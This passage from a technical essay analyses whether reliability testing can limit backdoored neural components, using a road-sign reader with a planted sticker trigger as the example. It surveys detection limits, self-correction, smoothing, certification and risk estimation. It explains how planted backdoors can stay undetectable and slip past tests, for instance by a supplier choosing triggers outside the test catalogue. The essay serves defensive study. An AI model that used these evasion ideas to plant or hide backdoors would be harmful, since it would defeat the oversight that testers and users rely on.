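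Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that does give the trainer an advantage, in networks with many layers. The trainer has a secret change to the input, z, that leaves the network's output almost the same, whereas a sticker is a small change that produces a different answer. In a system that compares faces or files by the network's outputs for them, the trainer could use z to make two different inputs look like a match.

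Their proof places three restrictions on the network. The first layer must be a fixed matrix of random numbers that compresses n inputs into a smaller number, m. The remaining layers must keep small changes fairly small and large ones fairly large. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are. Many networks in use do not meet the first two conditions, so the result does not show that someone could hide such a backdoor in every model a buyer might download.

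When the conditions hold, the distributions of honest and backdoored networks differ by a total variation distance of about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, this distance is about 0.1. Given an even mix of honest and backdoored networks, an inspector with unlimited computing power could then classify at most about 55 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

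Such a close match is possible because honest networks of this type also contain pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find these pairs efficiently, but the dishonest trainer knows one set of them because the trainer chose z first and then generated the matrix to fit it. An honest trainer could produce the same weights without knowing any of the pairs.

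Both constructions require the trainer to control the random numbers. A customer could therefore supply those numbers and require proof that the trainer used them, which is one of the possible defences Goldwasser and colleagues list. This is much harder when the customer is also paying for the trainer's expertise and can't specify the whole procedure in advance.

### Can one detector catch every backdoor?

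Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) studied backdoor detection without cryptography in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. An attacker may replace a share of the N training examples with poisoned ones. A detector receives the trained model and some clean examples, and must decide whether the attacker did so. They call a detector universal if it works for every kind of clean data and every kind of poisoned data that differs from the clean data by at least a set amount.

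If the number of possible examples is infinite, no universal detector can guarantee a better result than a coin toss. This remains true even if it receives the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean examples. If the number of possible examples is finite, say K, the training set must contain at least roughly

√(β · K · ln(1/(2α)))

examples, where α is the acceptable error rate and β is how far the clean and poisoned data may overlap. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions. With β at 0.01 and α at 0.05, the required number of training pictures has about 3,700 digits. Only the smallest tables of data come within reach.

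This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds. Every detector can be defeated by some combination of data and attack, but it may be one that no real attacker would face or choose. If clean and poisoned examples never overlap, β is zero and the bound disappears. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker, and accept that detectors that do so can work. The TrojAI teams assumed a great deal, since they could practise on sample models from each round, and Reese and colleagues found that the teams' detectors easily became too specialized in that round's backdoors.

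Pichler and colleagues also noticed that almost all researchers had tested their defences only on backdoored models, without reporting how often the defences would reject a clean one. TrojAI did better, since the three rounds used to evaluate PICCOLO, together with two newer attacks, supplied 1,907 clean models and 1,932 backdoored ones.

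## When does a low failure rate on random inputs also limit an attacker?

Pichler and colleagues concluded that a backdoor detector has to assume something about the attacker. Some guarantees depend instead on an assumption about the task. If the right answer for one input follows from the right answers for others, a user can work out the answer for the attacker's input from the answers for random inputs, without running the attacker's input itself. The failure rate on random inputs then limits what an attacker can do with any input, even if nobody finds the backdoor.

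### Programs that correct themselves

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published this idea in 1990 for programs that do arithmetic. The simplest case is a linear function, for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). A program P is supposed to compute f but gets a share e of all inputs wrong. Instead of asking for f(x), the user picks a random number r and calculates

P(x + r) − P(r)

If both answers are right, this equals f(x) + f(r) − f(r), which is f(x).

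For example, a program multiplies its input, a whole number from 0 to 999, by 37 and keeps the last three digits. Sums wrap round after 999. An attacker has planted a single wrong answer, at 123, where the right answer is 551. To get the answer for 123, the user picks r = 640, runs the program on 123 + r = 763 and on 640, and gets 231 and 680. The difference is −449, which wraps round to 551, so the user gets the right answer without ever giving the program the input 123.

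The method fails only if r is 0 or 123, because only then is one of the two questions 123. That happens 2 times in 1,000, twice the program's error rate. In general, r is equally likely to be any input, and so is x + r, whatever x is. Each question has a probability e of getting a wrong answer, so the chance that at least one of them does is at most 2e, even if an attacker picked x.

The user can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the most common result. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) works through an example in which the program gets one input in five wrong. Each attempt then fails at most two times in five, so the user can make the vote as reliable as they want by adding attempts. If the failure rate e is 1 in 10,000, the majority of five attempts is wrong at most about once in 12 billion votes.

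An ordinary test record can therefore limit an attacker. A run of 30,000 random tests without a failure supports an e of at most 1 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, and the limit on the vote then holds for every input. The earlier rule for a change of profile was useless against the sticker because M was 2 trillion. Here M is 1 for each question, because each has the same distribution as the tests. However, the tests must cover all inputs evenly, which an operational profile rarely does.

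Testers can estimate e without a test oracle. Warmbrand describes checking whether P(x + y) equals P(x) + P(y) for random pairs. A program that always returned zero would pass, so a further check compares the outputs for neighbouring inputs. For programs meant to multiply two numbers and return the remainder after division by a third number, about 5,000 checks of the first kind and 140 of the second would reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any that are wrong on at least 1 input in 16.

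The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot predict r and the program has no memory. A program that remembered the question x + r could subtract the next question, r, to recover x and then give a suitable wrong answer. In *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, Wasserman and Blum argued for building checkers and correctors into everyday software and preparing their random numbers in advance, so that the checkers and correctors could keep up with real-time systems. Those stored numbers would have to stay secret from an attacker.

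The method extends to polynomials. For a polynomial of degree d, the user asks about d + 1 random points and uses the answers to calculate the value at x. *Self-Correcting Polynomial Programs* (1996) cites a result by Blum and colleagues showing that this works if e is at most 1/(4(d + 1)), or 1 in 44 for degree 10. The method takes too many questions when the degree is large.

A sign reader has no comparable property. Adding the pixel values of a stop sign image to those of a random picture produces static, and the correct label for static, if there is one, doesn't help determine the correct label for the stop sign.

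### Nearly linear and nearly polynomial tasks

Learned components often predict a quantity from measurements, and the true relationship is rarely exactly linear. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) extends self-correction to relationships that are close to linear or polynomial. The method mitigates backdoors without needing to detect them. The attacker may build the model and choose the input, but does not control the true relationship. The defender only needs to run the model.

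The original trick fails for measurements because they have a limited range. If inputs lie between 0 and 1, x is 0.9 and r is 0.5, then x + r is 1.4, which is outside the range where the model was tested. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a straight line through x, query the model at both, and extrapolate to x. Each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, so the model is probably accurate there. They repeat this and take the median so that a few very wrong answers have little effect.

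If the inputs have 100 measurements each and fill a ball centred on x, the correct method picks most of its points near the surface, where most of the volume is. A point picked evenly along a radius would fall in the inner half of that radius half the time, but the region within half the radius of x holds only about 1 part in 10³⁰ of the ball's volume. An attacker could make every answer in that region wrong without affecting the test results.

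This makes small errors grow, because the two points are usually close together and far from x. With n measurements, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs to guarantee an error of at most δ on the attacker's input. If a model predicts house prices from 10 measurements, guaranteeing an error of at most £20,000 would require it to be within £100 for most houses. With 100 measurements, it would have to be within £10. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so errors would grow about 3 million times. The proof also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over their range, which is not true of houses or photographs.

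If the noise in the true data is harmless and the defender has some labelled examples, a second method reduces the growth from about n to about n^0.9. It also stops the attacker from pushing the average prediction up or down.

For polynomials of degree d, errors grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, ignoring constants. With 10 measurements and degree 3 this is already 729,000. Goldwasser and colleagues show that large growth is unavoidable if the defender wants to recover the true value. Take 10,000 measurements confined to a ball of radius 1, and compare a polynomial that is zero everywhere with

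(1 − |x|²)²

where |x| is the distance from the centre. At the centre they differ by 1. Everywhere else except in about 2 parts in 10²² of the ball, they differ by less than 1 in 10,000. Random tests would almost never reveal which polynomial was the true one, even though nobody had planted anything.

The results are more practical for some yes-or-no tasks, including small decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of questions. The defender runs the suspect model to find which combinations of features matter, then uses separate labelled data to estimate how much each one matters. An attacker can't hide or add an important combination without changing so many answers that an accuracy test would detect the change. For trees that ask at most 6 questions about 64 yes-or-no features, the theorem applies only if the model's error rate is at most about 1 in 147,000. By the 3/p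 rule, showing this would take about 442,000 tests without a failure. Every combination of feature values must again be equally likely.

Nobody has shown that road sign labels come close to any of these simple functions. Goldwasser and colleagues leave the search for broader families of functions that occur in real data to future work. They also show that for tasks whose right answers follow no pattern, running the suspect model gives a defender essentially no advantage over training a new one from random examples.

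### Averaging over noise

A slightly altered picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign. Randomised smoothing relies on this regularity in pictures. The user makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and averages the answers or takes a vote.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors that smoothing neutralises any backdoor whose trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. The proof holds for any network, including one built by an attacker. The smoothed answers stay accurate only if the true answers vary smoothly, and accuracy falls as the noise increases.

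The size of a trigger relative to the noise depends on the length of the change it makes, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual numbers. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness, a trigger that changes 65 numbers by 0.01 each has a length of about 0.08. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in every number, this trigger shifts the distribution of noisy copies by about a third of a standard deviation, which can change the vote by at most about 13 percentage points.

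A sticker changes the image much more. Suppose it covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each pixel's three colour values by 0.5. The change then has a length of √(1,200 × 0.25), or about 17, which is 69 times the standard deviation of the noise. The noisy copies with and without the sticker hardly overlap, so the smoothing theorem gives no protection. To reduce the change to one standard deviation, the noise would need a standard deviation about 17 times the full range from black to white, which would make every sign unrecognisable.

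Even moderate noise can substantially reduce accuracy. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained a network on small photographs with noise added. At a standard deviation of 0.15, it classified 77.5 per cent of noisy test pictures correctly, while an ordinary network classified 95 per cent of clean ones correctly.

A defender therefore has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger one. The 2022 paper adds that error-correcting codes, which let a message survive some damage, could make even a digital-signature backdoor resistant to noise.

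Smoothing gives weaker protection than self-correction because it evaluates the network only at points close to the attacker's input. An attacker can make the network wrong everywhere near one picture without noticeably raising its overall failure rate. Self-correction evaluates the network at points spread over the whole range of inputs, where a low failure rate means that most outputs are right.

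### How close is a rare failure?

Noise can also show how far an attacker has to move a picture to cause a mistake. Ford and colleagues started with a correctly classified picture and added noise with standard deviation σ to every number. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and a share μ of the noisy copies falls on the wrong side, the distance from the picture to the nearest mistake is

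−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share μ of the curve below it. With σ at 0.1 and 1 per cent of the copies wrong, the distance is 0.23. For a small photograph of 3,072 numbers, the noise itself has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. The nearest mistake is thus about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Noise spreads its length over thousands of directions, while an attacker can move straight towards the boundary.

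Neural networks' boundaries aren't flat, but the formula gave roughly the right distance for most of the pictures that Ford and colleagues tested. One network labelled 1 in 1,000 noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such mistake would be at a distance of 0.246, and a deliberate search found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found a mistake at 0.024.

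If the boundary is flat, a low failure rate in noise also limits an attacker. If 30,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.1 produce no mistakes, the failure rate μ is at most about 1 in 10,000, and the attacker has to move the picture by at least 0.37. The noise test can also expose weak defences. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that other researchers had already broken, and none had improved the network's performance in noise. However, one digit classifier had learned to resist small deliberate changes but did no better in noise, because its boundary was not close to flat.

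A planted backdoor need not have a flat boundary either. It can put a tiny region of failures right next to one picture, or next to every picture, as the parity backdoor does. Adding random noise to such a picture would almost never produce a failure, even though one is very close.

Even without a planted backdoor, rare failures can be close to ordinary inputs. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality (1975) applies to points drawn from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. If a share μ < 1/2 of these points fails, then at least half of all points lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of a failure, whatever the shape of the failing region. Failures are as far away as possible when the region's boundary is flat.

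A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a point with 150,528 coordinates. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the typical length of the noise is √150,528, or about 388. The theorem then gives these distances:

| Probability of failure | Half of all points are at least this close to a failure | Share of the typical noise length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 | 1.0% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0 | 1.5% |
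| 1 in 2 trillion | 7.1 | 1.8% |
| 2⁻⁶⁴ | 9.1 | 2.3% |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | 13.1 | 3.4% |

Random testing would in practice never find a failure with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, yet half of all inputs are within about 13 standard deviations of an input that triggers it. That distance is small compared with the length of ordinary noise. An attacker can't learn which direction to move in from the theorem, but one who planted the failure would already know.

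The points in the table are pure static, and real photographs may behave differently. Ford and colleagues point out that theorems of this kind need an exact description of the distribution, so they usually deal with simple artificial ones. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so road pictures fill only a small and irregular part of the space of possible pictures. They might form separate clusters with wide gaps between them, and a rare failing region in one cluster could be far from every picture in another. We can't tell from the failure rate measured in ordinary driving whether this is the case, because that rate doesn't describe the shape of the clusters or where the failures lie.

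### Checking each input as it arrives

A defender can also examine each input in use and refuse to act on it if it looks like a trigger. Christiano and colleagues analysed this defence as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest model f from some class of models.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class that differs from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
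4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender may inspect the model and see its answers on random inputs. The result depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model for every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Rules that output yes for every number above some threshold have VC dimension 1. A threshold can be chosen to give either answer for a single number, but no threshold gives yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger. Flat boundaries in a space of 100 measurements have VC dimension 101.

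If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best chance of winning is

1 − (a constant) · (VC dimension) · ε

or one half if that is greater. The defence therefore works well when ε is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender trains several new models, each on a fresh sample of random inputs labelled by the suspect model, and refuses an input if most of the new models disagree with the suspect model on it. Each sample must have fewer than about 1/ε examples, so that it probably contains none of the altered inputs, but many more than the VC dimension, so that the new model can learn from it. Both are possible only if ε is small enough.

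For the flat boundary with 100 measurements and an ε of 1 in a million, the constants in the proof give the defender about a 0.15 per cent chance of losing. Each new model would train on about 200,000 examples. A rarer trigger is easier to catch in this game, although harder to find by testing. If the sign reader's class had a VC dimension of 10 million (an invented figure) and the backdoor changed 1 answer in 2 trillion, the defender would lose at most about 1 game in 13,000.

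The learning method in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any class that a fast algorithm can learn, but they also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defence works for all logic circuits of moderate size. The attacker scrambles the circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which input it treats specially. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no fast defence can work for every network. Ordinary training probably wouldn't produce this construction, but a malicious supplier could build it deliberately.

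Decision trees allow a much faster defence when all inputs are equally likely. A branch with k questions receives 1 input in 2^k, so a backdoor that changes very few answers needs a long branch. The defender counts the questions and refuses any input that needs too many. In a tree with 1,000 endings, a defender who refuses inputs that need 21 or more questions turns away fewer than 1 random input in 2,000. If the backdoor changes at most 1 answer in 4.4 trillion, the defender will almost always refuse a randomly drawn trigger.

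A neural network has no branches to count, and monitoring for unusual activity inside a model may not work. Christiano and colleagues give an example of two logic formulas that disagree on a single input, the trigger. In the backdoored formula, every component receives each possible combination of its own inputs at least one time in eight during random use, so the trigger doesn't produce a rare combination at any component.

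The whole theory also requires the trigger to be chosen at random after the attacker has settled on the honest model. Without this rule, the defender can be reduced to guessing even when the VC dimension is 1. Suppose each model outputs yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an honest model that outputs yes only on the trigger, and a backdoored one that outputs yes only on some other random input. In both cases, the defender would see a model that outputs no on the input being checked and yes on a random input elsewhere, so it couldn't tell the two cases apart.

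In Goldwasser and colleagues' work on self-correction, the attacker picks the input but has no control over the distribution or the true answers. In the game, by contrast, the attacker picks the distribution and the input is drawn from it at random. The sticker attack is closer to the self-correction setting, because the attacker decides which signs get the sticker. A defence that catches 9,999 of 10,000 random triggers may still miss the last one, and an attacker who can choose any trigger would use that one.

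## Can the chance of an attack be put into a reliability claim?

A fleet owner might want a single figure that covers both accidents and attacks. Producing one requires describing the attacker statistically, as the operational profile describes rain and mud. Some reliability engineers have tried to do this, while many security researchers prefer to ask what the cleverest possible opponent could do.

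### Effort in place of time

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, objected to the security ratings of their day. The US government's Orange Book graded computer systems by the safeguards their designers had built in, but the grade did not measure how well a system would resist attack in use. Littlewood and colleagues wanted a measure of that resistance, modelled on the failure rate. In their scheme, a security breach corresponds to a failure, a vulnerability to a fault, and the attackers and ordinary users together to the operational profile.

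Hours of use are a poor yardstick for security, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues therefore measured the effort that attackers spend, which could include money, hours, skill and practice on a copy of the system elsewhere. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function is

R(e) = P(E > e)

or the chance that the system is still unbreached after effort e. In the simplest case, breaches occur at a constant rate λ per unit of effort, and R(e) is e^(−λe). The zero-failure bound then carries over. If hired attackers spend 1,000 hours without getting in, λ is at most about 3 per 1,000 hours at 95 per cent confidence. To turn this into a yearly risk, the owner also has to know how much effort attackers will spend in a year, and Littlewood and colleagues left that problem aside.

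They also doubted that the rate would be constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so success should become less likely as they put in more effort, but they also learn from their failures, which makes success more likely. These two effects might cancel out. The rate might also be close to constant for an owner who faces many unrelated attackers, each making a small effort.

Littlewood and colleagues thought that experiments would have to settle such questions. In *On measurement of operational security*, Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues described a pilot experiment to find out whether the necessary data could be collected. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) used two experiments to investigate how to measure attackers' effort and reward. This early work was still far from producing a breach rate that a system's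 owner could compare with a failure rate.

Littlewood and colleagues thought that attacks through deliberately planted faults, such as Trojan horses, were perhaps the hardest kind to model, and left them out of their detailed analysis. The attacker spends the effort before the system goes into service, and triggering the fault afterwards takes almost none.

The sticker backdoor shows the difficulty, because R depends on what the attacker knows. If the backdoor works nine times in ten, R drops from 1 to 0.1 for the person who planted it after they put up one sticker. For an outsider who tries random stickers, of which one in a million works, R is still about 0.99 after 10,000 attempts. A thousand hours of failed attacks by hired testers is therefore some evidence about outsiders but hardly any about the planter.

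### The worst possible moment

Two years later, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham wrote about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify each other. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet experts kept publishing faulty ones. Anderson and Needham blamed the opponent, who can alter messages at will. They compared designing a protocol to programming a computer that gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrasted this with programming Murphy's computer, where a program has to cope with random errors and mistakes (Schneier, 2001, *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*).

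One of their examples is a British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while its central computers were busy overnight. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card, so that a machine could check it by itself. But nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, then used his own PIN to withdraw that person's money. Honest withdrawals never involve an altered card, so a tester could have sampled millions of them without finding the flaw.

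Needham had made a mistake of this kind himself. In 1978 he and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in which two people, Alice and Bob, prove who they are by decrypting each other's random numbers. Seventeen years later, Gavin Lowe noticed that if Alice contacts a dishonest third person, Charlie, he can impersonate her to Bob by relaying her messages. Burrows, Abadi and Needham had reported a different attack on the protocol in 1989. A flaw in another protocol went unnoticed for twelve years.

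Anderson and Needham recommended both formal proofs and rules of thumb, the most important being that designers should state every assumption explicitly. They admitted that formal methods could not yet handle every protocol. Worst-case reasoning has its own weakness, because a proof covers only the attacks its assumptions allow, and the attacker can look for others.

### Ten bugs out of a million

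Testers and attackers do not compete on equal terms, even when nobody has planted a backdoor. *Assurance and Sustainability* (Anderson, 2020) shows this with a simplified calculation. Suppose a large product has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. Ahmed, an attacker, can do 10,000 hours of testing a year. Brian, who defends the system, has the source code and a large staff, and can do 100 million hours a year.

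Together the bugs appear about once every 1,000 hours, so Ahmed finds about 10 in a year and Brian about 100,000. But Brian has found only a tenth of all the bugs, so the chance that he has found any particular one of Ahmed's is about 10 per cent. Ahmed needs only one bug that Brian missed, and the chance that Brian has found all ten is about 1 in 10 billion. At this pace, for a 95 per cent chance of success, Brian would need 30 years to find one particular bug and 53 years to find all ten.

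The result depends on there being many unrelated bugs. Anderson suggested some ways to avoid it in *Why Information Security is Hard*, which contains an earlier version of the calculation. One repair may remove a whole class of bugs, or designers may make the critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly. If only 1 per cent of the bugs affect security, Ahmed finds about one every ten years instead of ten a year, but he can recruit helpers.

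The calculation also assumes that both sides test at random. Anderson notes in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that real testers concentrate on what interests them or is easy to try, and that experienced ones look first at recently added code. Researchers have long argued about how closely real software fits the model. Anderson recounts in *Security Engineering* that Eric Rescorla thought removing one bug made little difference to an attacker's chance of finding another. But Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that the rate of newly disclosed vulnerabilities in the core of the OpenBSD operating system fell over six years, so defenders can sometimes make progress.

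A planted backdoor gives the attacker a much greater advantage. Ahmed would know his bug from the start of the year, and Brian would have to find that particular one. If the trigger is a sticker that a car meets by chance once in a trillion miles, then at 25 miles an hour it would appear once in 40 billion hours. If Brian spent his 100 million hours on ordinary driving, he would have a 0.25 per cent chance of meeting it.

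### Adding attacks to the operational profile

A tester could try to include the attacker by adding attacks to the profile. Let α be the share of inputs that come from attackers, and let A be the distribution of those inputs. If the component fails at rate p on ordinary inputs and at rate a on inputs drawn from A, its overall failure rate is

(1 − α) · p + α · a

This has the same form as the earlier split between signs with and without the sticker. The arithmetic is correct, but the tester must draw attacks from A to measure a.

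Suppose 1 per cent of a tester's 30,000 test signs are stop signs with stickers, chosen at random from a catalogue of a million designs that includes the trigger. The chance that at least one of these 300 signs has the trigger is 0.03 per cent. If the sign reader gets all 300 right, the zero-failure bound puts a at no more than 1 per cent. That bound is correct for an attacker who picks designs from the catalogue at random, but the real attacker uses the trigger every time and succeeds nine times in ten.

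To sample the real attacker's inputs, the tester would need to know the secret trigger, and would then have no need of the estimate.

Unlike the weather, attackers can also respond to the tests. A dishonest supplier who has seen the catalogue can choose a sticker that isn't in it, or train the network to read all the catalogue's stickers correctly. Keeping the test inputs secret prevents this, though it doesn't make the tests more likely to hit the trigger. Once the reader is in service, the attacker still chooses which junction to attack and when, and a dishonest supplier can plant something new in the next update. Littlewood and colleagues accepted much of this. They expected attackers to abandon failed ideas and invent new ones, and concluded that security would never have the fixed operational profile that reliability testing relies on.

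Some hostile behaviour is regular enough to include in an operational profile. People paint graffiti on road signs every year, in roughly the same places and styles, and few of them intend to fool a neural network. A tester could estimate how often this happens and add it to the profile. An estimate of how likely one person with a grudge is to use a secret backdoor trigger would be much less reliable.

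### Two claims about the same reader

Instead of guessing how attackers behave, a tester can make a separate claim about the worst they could do. Let T be the set of triggers that the claim covers, such as every sticker up to a certain size. As before, F(x) is 1 if the component fails on input x and 0 if it doesn't. Let F(x, τ) be 1 if adding trigger τ to x produces the answer the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. The two quantities are then

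failure rate under the profile: p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

highest attack success rate: s_max = the largest value, over all τ in T, of Σ P(x) · F(x, τ)

For an attack on stop signs, the sum for s_max runs only over stop signs, with their probabilities scaled to total 1. In words, the two claims might look like this:

| | Failure rate under the profile | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a claim | The reader gets at most 1 ordinary sign in 10,000 wrong | No sticker of up to 20 by 20 pixels turns more than 10% of stop signs into speed-limit signs |
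| Evidence needed | Random tests from the profile | A proof that covers every allowed sticker |
| Effect of one bad result | One misread sign raises the estimate slightly | One sticker that works on most stop signs disproves the claim |
| Main assumption | Use continues to resemble the tests | The attacker uses a trigger from the allowed set |

For the invented sign reader with the backdoor, p is 6 in 10,000 and s_max is at least 0.9. Another sign reader with a much worse p could have a much lower s_max.

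Even a network with no planted backdoor may fail the worst-trigger claim because of natural weaknesses. A car's owner may still have good reason to reject such a network, because a stranger could exploit those weaknesses.

A network with the parity backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues could satisfy the claim in the table even though its maker could change its answer on any picture. The backdoor needs a different small change for each picture. A fixed patch would almost never set it off, because the parities also depend on the rest of the picture. Covering this attack would take a stronger claim that lets the attacker choose a new trigger for every input.

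### Sampling the pictures and checking every trigger

Pham and Sun (2022) used random tests to support a claim about the worst trigger. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, describes their method as a combination of statistical sampling and abstract interpretation. The method aims to certify that no trigger of a given shape, applied unchanged to every picture, reaches a given success rate.

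Abstract interpretation runs a network on ranges of values instead of single ones. To cover every possible patch at once, the program lets each pixel in the patch lie anywhere between black and white, then calculates limits on the network's outputs. If "stop" still scores highest at the limits most favourable to the attacker, no patch can change the answer. These limits can be wider than the true range. For example, if a is between 0 and 1, a simple program may calculate that 2a − a lies between −1 and 2, although it equals a. The program may therefore fail to prove something true, but any proof it finds is valid.

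The sampling works like this:

1. Draw a small batch of K random pictures from the profile.
2. Try to prove that no single trigger works on all K of them.
3. Repeat with new batches.

Suppose that some trigger works on at least a share θ of pictures. It then works on all K pictures in a random batch with probability at least θ^K, and whenever it does, the proof must fail. If the proof succeeds on every one of n batches, either no such trigger exists or the tester has been lucky, with a probability of at most

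(1 − θ^K)^n

Setting this to 5 per cent gives the number of batches needed. With five pictures in each batch:

| Trigger success rate to rule out | Batches that must all pass | Pictures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 4 | 20 |
| 70% or more | 17 | 85 |
| 50% or more | 95 | 475 |
| 10% or more | About 300,000 | 1.5 million |

A tester can use twenty pictures to rule out a trigger that works nine times in ten. The tester samples only the pictures and doesn't need to sample the secret trigger, because the proof covers all triggers. Larger batches make each proof easier to obtain, since a trigger has to work on more pictures at once, but the tester then needs more batches to rule out the same success rate.

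The proof is the hard part. Wurm studied a strict version of the question, which asks whether any patch makes the network give the attacker's answer on every allowed input. The network uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and each pixel in the patch takes one of a limited set of values, as in a digital photograph. Wurm showed that deciding whether such a patch exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

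This hierarchy sorts problems by how "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. Checking whether one known patch always works is a first-level problem, because one picture on which it fails is enough to show that it doesn't. Asking whether some patch works on every picture is a second-level problem, because anyone who finds a patch must still check it against all the pictures. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to the second level and is at least as hard as every other problem there.

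The proof turns a two-player logic puzzle into a network. The first player sets some yes-or-no variables, then the second player sets the rest and tries to satisfy every condition in a list. The patch contains the first player's choices, and the rest of the picture contains the second player's. The network counts the satisfied conditions and gives the attacker's answer unless all are met. A patch that works on every picture is therefore a winning first move, so a method that could always determine whether such a patch exists could solve every puzzle of this kind.

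Even with a tool that can check one patch against every picture, a method that uses the tool only a modest number of times cannot give the right answer for every network, unless the levels of the hierarchy turn out to be the same. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are. Trying every patch works only when there are few of them, and a colour patch of 20 by 20 pixels has about 10²⁸⁹⁰ versions.

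The theorem is about the hardest networks, such as one built from a logic puzzle, which has little in common with a trained sign reader. A method such as Pham and Sun's may work well on many real networks and produce no answer on others. The strict version also doesn't cover the invented sticker, because the sticker fails one time in ten. It is not known whether the problem is as hard when pixel values are continuous.

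Continuous values can also produce false alarms. In Wurm's networks, a pixel value of 1 means yes, 0 means no, and one half counts as neither, so a patch that uses one half can seem to work when no patch of real pixel values would. Wurm suggests that this may help explain why trigger inversion, which adjusts pixels gradually, sometimes finds "triggers" that nobody planted. Natural weaknesses in clean networks are another explanation, and there is more direct evidence for them.

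### Multiplying out the risk

An owner may still want to know how many attacks to expect. Littlewood and colleagues suggested estimating the chance that a system is free of planted faults separately from how well it resists attack in use. Following that suggestion, the expected number of failures caused by a planted backdoor is

expected attack failures a year = chance the component is backdoored × attacker-made exposures a year × s

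An exposure here is one car approaching one sign on which the attacker has put the sticker. The number of exposures is the number to expect if the backdoor exists. As an illustration with invented figures, take a 1 in 1,000 chance of a backdoor, 100 exposures a year and an attack success rate of 0.9:

0.001 × 100 × 0.9 = 0.09

If 1,000 fleets had readers from different suppliers, each with the same risk, about 999 of them would have no attack failures and one would have about 90 a year. The average of one failure every eleven years therefore doesn't describe a typical fleet.

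The owner learns almost nothing about any of the three factors from clean operational tests. A tampered reader is almost as likely to pass 30,000 ordinary tests as an untampered one, so passing lowers the 1 in 1,000 chance of a backdoor by only about one part in 70 million. The number of exposures depends on what an attacker does once the reader is on the road, and nobody has much reason to attack a reader on a test track. If none of the 30,000 signs had the sticker, the tests can't measure s, because the results would have been the same whether the backdoor worked nine times in ten or one time in ten.

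The three figures therefore have to come from elsewhere, and they may be little better than guesses. If the chance of a backdoor could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the exposures anywhere from 10 a year to the 2,000 cars that pass one busy stop sign in a day, the estimate ranges from about 0.001 to 18 failures a year. Adding this estimate to the ordinary failure rate would also hide it, because the fleet that reads 10 million signs a day misreads about 2 million a year without any attack. But an attacker can choose the junction where a misreading does the most harm.

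The formula is more useful for comparing precautions. If a tester proved that no sticker of the allowed size worked more than one time in ten, and the attacker's sticker was no larger than that, the expected number of failures in the illustration would fall from 0.09 to at most 0.01. Halving the chance of a backdoor, by choosing a supplier more carefully or inspecting the training data, would halve the expected number of failures. Another 30,000 clean tests would leave that number at 0.09.
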